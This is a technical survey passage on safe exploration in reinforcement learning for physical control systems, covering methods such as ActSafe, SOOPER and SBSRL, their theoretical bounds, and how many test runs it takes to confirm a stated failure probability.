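Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum. The nominal model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. This version lacks the guarantee about exploration and fixes β at 2.

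### Optimism, posterior sampling and pessimism

Reinforcement learning has two standard ways of deciding what to try. With *optimism*, the learner plans with whichever plausible model predicts the highest reward. With *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, it draws one model at random from the posterior and plans as if it were correct. Suppose one route is known to earn 10, and the estimate for another is 8 with a standard deviation of 3. An optimistic learner that adds two standard deviations values the second route at 14 and tries it. Posterior sampling tries it with a probability of about 25%. With either method, the new data reduce the uncertainty, so the learner stops trying the route if it turns out to be worse.

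Safety requires *pessimism*, which means judging each policy by the least favourable plausible model. A learner that is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward can still get stuck on a poor policy. In the example with the wall at 1, suppose that stopping at 0.3 earns 1, stopping at 0.9 earns 5, and all other positions earn nothing. After one trial at 0.3, the learner can certify commands up to 0.65. The best certified command is still 0.3, so it repeats that command forever. A trial at 0.65 would earn nothing, but it would let the learner certify 0.825, and a trial there would let it certify 0.9. As and colleagues raise this objection to both optimism and posterior sampling, because both select policies for reward and not for enlarging the safe set.

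In the 2026 experiments of Zhou and colleagues, LC³ has no safety constraint and plans with a model drawn from the posterior. Their learner explores in a similar way but adds a barrier filter with a conformal margin. This margin is equally wide everywhere, so it does not keep the system out of a region just because the model has no data there. This avoids the conflict between learning and safety, but the first visit to a new region is safe only if the model's errors there are no larger than its earlier errors.

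### Exploring first and pursuing reward later

In its first phase, ActSafe ignores the task reward and chooses, among the policies it classifies as safe, the one with the highest total model uncertainty along its trajectory. After a fixed number of episodes, it optimizes the reward under the same safety constraint.

As in the example with the wall, safety spreads from known policies to similar ones. Let P(π′) be the highest expected cost of a known safe policy π′ under any plausible model, and let D(π, π′) bound how much the cost can differ between that policy and a new one, π. The new policy joins the safe set if

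P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b,

where b is the cost limit.

The practical version instead accepts any policy whose own worst-case cost is at most b. As and colleagues call this set more conservative, but it may also admit policies unlike any known safe one. Those policies are still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models. The harder problem is computing the worst case, which the implementation approximates without the original guarantee.

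With Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without any safety cost. A version that relied only on the mean prediction and an exploration method without constraints were both unsafe, but ActSafe earned less reward than either afterwards. In the camera-based tasks, ActSafe had some violations, but far fewer than earlier methods. In tasks where reward was rare, it also did much better than a learner that optimized only for reward.

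### Uncertainty bonuses with a safe fallback

A long exploration phase wastes episodes if the learner could already have been doing the task. Wendl and colleagues pursue both aims at once by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. The learner maximises

expected reward + λ × expected total model uncertainty

and gradually shifts towards reward as the uncertainty shrinks.

The SOOPER algorithm starts with a cautious policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy until the episode ends. If the sum reaches the limit, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 2 and the cost so far is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, SOOPER allows an action if the pessimistic estimate is 1.2 but not if it is 1.6.

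The new policy trains in simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from there, so training favors avoiding the handover whenever the new policy can safely collect more. The training problem has no constraint, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

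The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of each step. The theorem requires the penalty's weight to be

C (γ / (1 − γ)) (1 + √q) β / σ_ε,

where q is the number of state variables, σ_ε is the standard deviation of the noise and C is a constant at least as large as the highest cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, q = 4, β = 6.6 and σ_ε = 0.02, the weight is about 98,000. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 98 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, and the cautious policy would be in control almost all the time. A practical learner needs a much smaller weight, for which the proof does not hold.

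### Exploration as a constraint

The right size for an uncertainty bonus is hard to know. If the bonus is too large, the learner explores places irrelevant to the task, and if it is too small, the learner settles too early. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) presents an algorithm, SBSRL, that replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of exploration per episode.

1. Before learning, draw M complete dynamics functions from the GP prior.
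2. Before each episode, clip every function so that it stays within all the error bounds computed so far.
3. Choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean model, subject to two constraints. Its expected cost must be at most b − Δ_ζ under each of the M functions, and the model uncertainty it is expected to accumulate over the episode must be at least U_min.
4. Run the policy, update the model and repeat from step 2.
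5. When no policy meets both constraints, stop and return the best policy that meets the safety constraint alone.

If the most rewarding safe policy already visits enough uncertain places, the exploration constraint changes nothing.

The **safety theorem** guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that every policy the learner runs and the final policy have expected cost at most b. It assumes normally distributed noise, a known RKHS norm bound B, and the existence of a policy whose expected cost is below b by some margin Δ under every initially plausible model. It also requires enough samples that at least one lies within ζ of the true dynamics at every input, which the sample-count theorem of Prajapat and colleagues ensures.

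The tightening Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference between that sample and the truth:

Δ_ζ = ζ √q T² C_max / σ_ε,

where C_max is the highest cost per step. The formula comes from comparing the sample with the real system one step at a time. Their predictions for the next state differ by at most ζ√q, so the probability that this difference changes what happens at that step is at most ζ√q/σ_ε. If it does, the rest of the episode may cost up to TC_max more, and there are T steps at which this can happen. The tightening is larger when there is less noise, because noise hides small differences between models.

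This tightening must be smaller than the reserve Δ. For a system with one state variable, 200 steps, noise of 0.02, a cost of at most 1 per step and a reserve of 1, ζ must be below 0.0000005. The required number of samples is then impractically large unless the residual is extremely simple, and the experiments use far fewer.

The guarantee also limits expected cost rather than the probability of a violation. Bounding the expected number of unsafe steps could keep that probability below 2%, but b would have to be set to 0.02. The reserve would then have to be at most 0.02, and ζ would have to be 50 times smaller still.

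The optimality theorem shows why it is sensible to stop when step 3 has no solution. The clipped functions stay within the initial error bounds, so the policy assumed at the start still meets the safety constraint as long as those bounds are valid. If step 3 has no solution, the exploration constraint must be the cause, so every certified policy now has low uncertainty. The mean model, the samples and the real system therefore give nearly the same reward and cost for each of these policies.

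The final policy is then within a chosen accuracy ρ of the best policy that satisfies two conditions: its expected cost is below b by more than ρ + Δ_ζ, and a continuous path of policies that also meet this margin connects it to one of the initial policies. Certification can spread along the whole path because certified policies have accurate cost estimates and policies just beyond them have almost the same costs.

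This theorem also assumes that the prior mean and the kernel do not change too abruptly, and that the cube of the information gain Γ grows more slowly than the number of observations. Common smooth kernels satisfy both assumptions on a bounded set of inputs.

### Tests of SBSRL

The first tests used GP models on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five random seeds each. In both tasks, SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the constraint only on the mean model violated it in both, so checking several sampled models helped.

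On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before pursuing reward. The exploration constraint made little difference in the first episode, when almost any policy visits unfamiliar states. A higher threshold than the theory suggests may speed up learning in practice, so the user still has to tune it. However, the threshold is a minimum amount of uncertainty per episode, which is easier to interpret than the weight of a bonus.

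The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second and received 45 numbers as input, including past measurements to help it cope with delays. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the GP, and the learner started from a data set of real trajectories. Over three seeds, the learner improved on the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used only the mean cost estimate incurred higher costs.

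The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the tyres. A limit on the average cost still allows some collisions, unless the limit is zero. The tests also used too few seeds to provide much evidence about rare failures.

### How many episodes exploration takes

*Regret* measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the best policy. *Simple regret* is the shortfall of the final policy, and *cumulative regret* adds up the shortfalls of all the episodes:

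R(N) = Σ_n (return of the best policy − return of the policy in episode n).

Suppose the best policy earns 100 per episode. A learner that earns nothing for 50 episodes and then finds the best policy has a final simple regret of zero but a cumulative regret of 5,000. If another learner's cumulative regret after N episodes is 100√N, it loses about 700 in the first 50 episodes and reaches 5,000 after 2,500 episodes. Its average loss per episode approaches zero, as it does whenever cumulative regret grows more slowly than N. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on SOOPER's cumulative regret that grows more slowly than N. ActSafe and SBSRL have bounds on simple regret, which allow poor performance during exploration.

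A *sample-complexity bound* gives a number of episodes after which the simple regret is at most ρ. For ActSafe, the number n must satisfy

n / (Γβ⁴) ≥ K (H + 1) T⁶ / ρ²,

where H is the number of times the safe set has to expand and K collects the remaining constants. Halving ρ quadruples the right-hand side, and doubling the episode length T multiplies it by 64. The theoretical β² grows roughly in proportion to Γ, so n has to grow as Γ³. The bound for SBSRL also has the form Γ³/ρ², multiplied by a constant that depends on T and other features of the problem.

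The stopping rule shows how demanding these guarantees are. SBSRL's theoretical threshold is

U_min = ρσ_ε / (2GTβ),

where G is the highest reward or cost per step. Suppose the residual is an unknown constant push, so that every observation helps everywhere. If G = 1 and β stays fixed, the uncertainty falls below the threshold after about 4T³β²/ρ² episodes. With 200 steps, β = 6.6 and ρ = 20, a tenth of the highest possible return, this comes to 3.5 million episodes. In the pendulum experiments, ten or fewer were enough.

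More complicated residuals increase Γ. If we take the squared exponential kernel's growth rate of (ln N)^(D+1), set all other constants to 1 and use 200 steps per episode, n ≥ Γ³ requires about 200 million episodes for one input and about 6 × 10³⁴ for the five inputs of a cart-pole. These figures are crude, but they show that the bounds are useful for proving that exploration ends, not for planning how long it will take. The figures also rely on normally distributed noise. With other light-tailed noise, the bound for SBSRL grows exponentially with the episode length.

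A learner needs less data if it explores only as much as the task requires. In Lew and colleagues' method, a robot explores until some plan for reaching its goal is safe under every model in the confidence set, then carries out that plan. For example, a robot that has picked up an unknown payload first moves in ways that reveal how the payload affects it, and transports the payload once the remaining uncertainty is small enough for a safe plan. If an obstacle blocks every route, the robot never reaches the goal, but the safety guarantee still holds.

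## Testing whether the stated failure probability holds

Every guarantee so far depends on assumptions that an engineer cannot fully check, such as a norm bound or a calibrated model. Running the whole method many times and counting the failures tests the stated failure probability directly, but confirming a small probability this way takes more runs than most published experiments include.

### How many runs it takes

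If each of n independent runs fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 100 it is 3.0%, which is still too high to confirm a limit of 2%. The table gives the number of trials needed to confirm a limit with 95% confidence.

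| Limit to confirm | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Goodall and Belardinelli use the same calculation to explain why their shield does not check each recovery by sampling. Confirming a failure probability of 0.0001 with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulated recoveries before every action. (The paper prints 0.00001 at this point, which would take ten times as many.)

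When some runs fail, the 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives exact bounds on the failure probability. At the upper bound, the chance of observing that many failures or fewer is 2.5%, and at the lower bound, the chance of observing that many or more is 2.5%. Zhou and colleagues saw two failures in 100 quadrotor runs, which gives an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes a limit of 2% per run. The test was still large enough to expose a bad controller, since 81 of the 100 cart-pole runs without a margin failed, which puts the lower bound at about 72%.

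The textbook interval, which assumes a normal distribution, would run from −0.7% to 4.7% for the quadrotor, and it has zero width when there are no failures. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also rejects the Wilson interval, a common improvement, because it can contain the true value too rarely when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, but they reach the stated confidence at every sample size.

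A controller can meet a 2% failure limit and still fail a test that requires 149 runs without a failure. One that fails in 1% of runs has only a 22% chance of passing, while one that fails in 0.1% of runs has an 86% chance. An engineer who must demonstrate the 2% limit this way therefore needs a controller with a failure rate far below 2%.

The engineer also has to set the number of runs before testing starts. Suppose the engineer plans 149 runs, one fails, and the engineer extends the test to 236 runs, hoping for no more failures. A controller that fails in exactly 2% of runs then passes 7.5% of the time instead of 4.9%.

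### What counts as one run

The formulas require independent runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies finished policies with Clopper–Pearson intervals, meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. That is enough for a claim about a fixed policy, but a claim about training requires each run to repeat the training from the beginning, because all the episodes in one training run share the same early data and model errors.

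Counting steps instead of runs can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each cart-pole run by Zhou and colleagues had ten episodes of 200 steps, the 100 runs without a violation would contain 200,000 safe steps. Treating these steps as independent gives an upper bound of 0.0015% on the failure probability per step. But if a bad run could spend all its steps outside the safe set, the per-step bound would be 3%, the same as for whole runs. If no run could spend more than 20 of its 2,000 steps outside, the bound would be 0.03%. The data do not show how long violations can last, so the engineer has to know this to choose the right bound.

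The test also has to vary whatever the stated probability treats as random. Zhou and colleagues used the same true masses and the same wrong nominal model in every cart-pole run, so their 100 runs test the method on one residual. Testing a guarantee that averages over a Gaussian process posterior would require drawing a new residual from that posterior for each run.

A guarantee with a separate confidence parameter δ is even harder to test. Confirming δ = 0.01 takes at least 299 independently collected data sets. Checking that the policy trained on each one fails with probability at most α takes at least 149 episodes when α is 0.02, for a total of about 44,600 episodes, not counting training. Testing only the overall failure probability of about 3% takes 100 complete trainings with one test episode each, if none of them fails, but this cannot distinguish a few terrible policies from many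 slightly unsafe ones.

### The size of published tests

The table compares three papers that state a failure probability. All the tests are simulations. The last column gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure probability for the unit in the second column.

| Experiment | Independent runs | Runs with a failure | Permitted probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, cart-pole | 100 training runs | 0 | 2% per step | 3.0% |
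| Zhou and colleagues, quadrotor | 100 training runs | 2 | 2% per step | 6.2% |
| Mowbray and colleagues | 500 batches with one policy | 0 | 0.1% per batch | 0.6% |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, cart-pole | 5 training runs | 0 at the end of training | 2% per episode | 45% |

Mowbray and colleagues trained a policy on a GP model of an algae culture that produces the pigment lutein, then tested it on a simulation of the real process. They report a lower confidence bound of 1.0 on the probability of safety. This is presumably rounded, since 500 safe batches give a 95% lower bound of 0.994. A policy that failed three times as often as permitted would still have had a 22% chance of completing all 500 batches safely.

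In one larger test, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran each trained quadrotor policy from 1,000 starting states and found no violations, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on each policy's failure probability. The test imposed three constraints at once, a ceiling and a wall on either side.

Many other tests are much smaller. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) includes a real cart-pole but used five random seeds per experiment. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) kept the water levels in a set of tanks within limits over five iterations, or about 2,000 seconds. The later iterations used what the model had learned in the earlier ones, so statistically the five count as one run. A single run without a failure gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure probability. Without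 the safety layer, one level fell to 44.8%, just below its 45% limit, so the comparison was not very demanding either.

Papers also count violations differently. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 100 episodes for each setting but reports the percentage of steps that violated a constraint, which does not show how many episodes failed.

A percentage is less informative without the number of runs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and 11 of 17 (65%). Despite that gap, there is an 11% probability that the second policy is better. Similarly, a 98% safety rate could mean one failure in 50 runs, which gives an interval of 0.05% to 10.6% for the failure probability, or 20 failures in 1,000, which gives 1.2% to 3.1%.

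Comparing methods takes even more data. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same method, distinguishing failure rates of 2% and 4% takes about 1,140 trials per policy. These 2026 comparisons also come from the developers of one of the competing methods, who have more reason to tune their own method than the baselines.

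Large tests take a long time on hardware. At 0.02 seconds per step, 30,000 episodes of 200 steps take 33 hours of motion, and a one-minute reset after each episode would add 500 hours. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore studies how simulators can help compute confidence intervals for real performance. This seems harder for rare failures than for ordinary success rates, because a few real trials may contain no failures to check the simulator against.

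### Varying the permitted probability

A test at a single value of α cannot show whether the method's behaviour depends on α. A controller that never fails would pass at both α = 10% and α = 1%, but it would be more cautious than the user required. A better experiment varies α and plots the realised failure rate against the permitted one.

Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, ran such an experiment on a simulated voltage converter. Their controller is given a linear model of the converter but not the noise distribution. It tries different safety margins, records how often the constraint holds with each, and fits a GP to predict that frequency from the margin. It then uses the smallest margin that the GP predicts will satisfy the constraint often enough. They tested permitted violation rates from 40% down to 1% of time steps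 and compared the controller with three existing ones.

The learned margins brought the realised violation rate to within one percentage point of the permitted rate at every level. With uniformly distributed noise, two of the existing controllers had far fewer violations than permitted and higher costs, because they relied on Chebyshev inequalities. In a single step, the noise never exceeded 0.14 and had a standard deviation of 0.081. For a permitted rate of 10%, a margin of 0.112 would have been enough, but the one-sided Chebyshev margin is three standard deviations, or 0.24, which is larger than any possible disturbance. With normally distributed noise, one of these two controllers did about as well as the learned margins.

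Because the method matches the permitted rate so closely, it sometimes exceeds it. In one simulation with a limit of 10%, the constraint failed at 10.9% of 10,000 steps. This excess would be almost three standard errors if the steps were independent, but consecutive steps of a controlled system rarely are. The excess is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the permitted rate only up to a small tolerance. Capone and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may temporarily choose margins that cause many violations. The method therefore suits constraints that can be broken without much harm, such as temperature limits in a building. The results also provide little evidence about performance at a limit of 0.01%, which would allow only about two violations in 20,000 steps.

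Learned dynamics add model error. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) varies the required probability of safety for a vehicle model with wrong parameters and for a quadrotor whose dynamics a neural network learned. The test deliberately includes a mismatch, since the network was trained on data without noise but the simulated quadrotor had noise. The paper also measures how often the planner completes its task, which a stricter safety requirement can prevent.

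*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) reports that, on hardware, its confidence sets were valid at the prescribed level and the real system satisfied its chance constraints. Conditions differed little between calibration and testing, and the method's slight conservatism compensated for the difference. The experiment does not show whether these results would hold under a larger change.

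### When failures are rarer than permitted

A controller that fails far less often than α allows has usually lost some performance to loose bounds. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield is a likely example. It was allowed a 2% failure rate but had no failures at the end of training, and it earned only a fifth of CPO's reward when the cart-pole had to hold a target velocity. Some of the lost reward is due to the shield's backup policy. CPO failed 2% of the time, but it did not guarantee that its failure rate would stay there.

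Lower performance alone does not show that a bound is loose. The policy of Mowbray and colleagues scored about 8% less than a plan optimised without regard to uncertainty, but that plan satisfied the constraints in only 5% to 7% of runs. The 8% loss may therefore be necessary to keep failures within the permitted rate of 0.1%. Seeing no failures in 500 batches would not show that the bound is loose either, because a policy that failed at the full permitted rate would have a 61% chance of that result.

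### When failures are more common than permitted

If failures occur more often than the stated probability, some assumption is false. The kernel may be wrong, as in the experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, where too long a length-scale made the error bound fail at a rate above δ. The model may also be unable to represent the dynamics. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that is linear in a fixed list of functions of the state, with a margin for the remaining error. On a simulated quadrotor following a path, this error was small, and the filter cut the violation rate from 12.55% to 0.40%. On the simulated robots Walker and HalfCheetah, the error was large, and neither the filter nor any other method tested reliably enforced a speed limit. The best of the other methods had a violation rate of 3.34% on Walker.

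The quadrotor result also depended on a barrier function designed for the delay between thrust and height, since one based on height alone did not work.

A delay the engineer does not know about is more dangerous. Suppose the one-variable cart is at 0.5, the wall is at 1, and the filter lets the cart cover 70% of the remaining distance at each step. The filter permits a command of 0.35, but the motor responds one step late, so the cart is still at 0.5 when the filter permits another 0.35. The first command then takes the cart to 0.85, and the second takes it past the wall to 1.2. More data will not fix a model whose only inputs are the current position and command, because the error depends on the previous command. Adding the previous command to the state would fix the model.

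Sometimes the controller relaxes the constraint. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* replaces some of its chance constraints with penalties and notes that the desired confidence is then no longer guaranteed. α still appears in the formula, but the optimiser may exceed it whenever doing so lowers the total objective, including the penalty.

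There is little evidence from hardware that failures occur more often than the stated probability. The closest case here is Peng and colleagues' wheeled robot, which kept its required distance only most of the time, against a target of 99%. The five scenarios tested are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they do not separate the effect of an operator steering the obstacle from the effect of errors in the robot's model.

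Recording the one-step prediction errors as well as the violations would help separate such causes. If the errors exceed their stated bound too often, the model or its kernel is wrong. If they stay within the bound but whole trajectories still fail too often, the method probably combines errors over time incorrectly, for instance by treating them as independent. Errors that correlate with the previous command suggest a delay, and errors that grow from one day to the next suggest that the system has changed.
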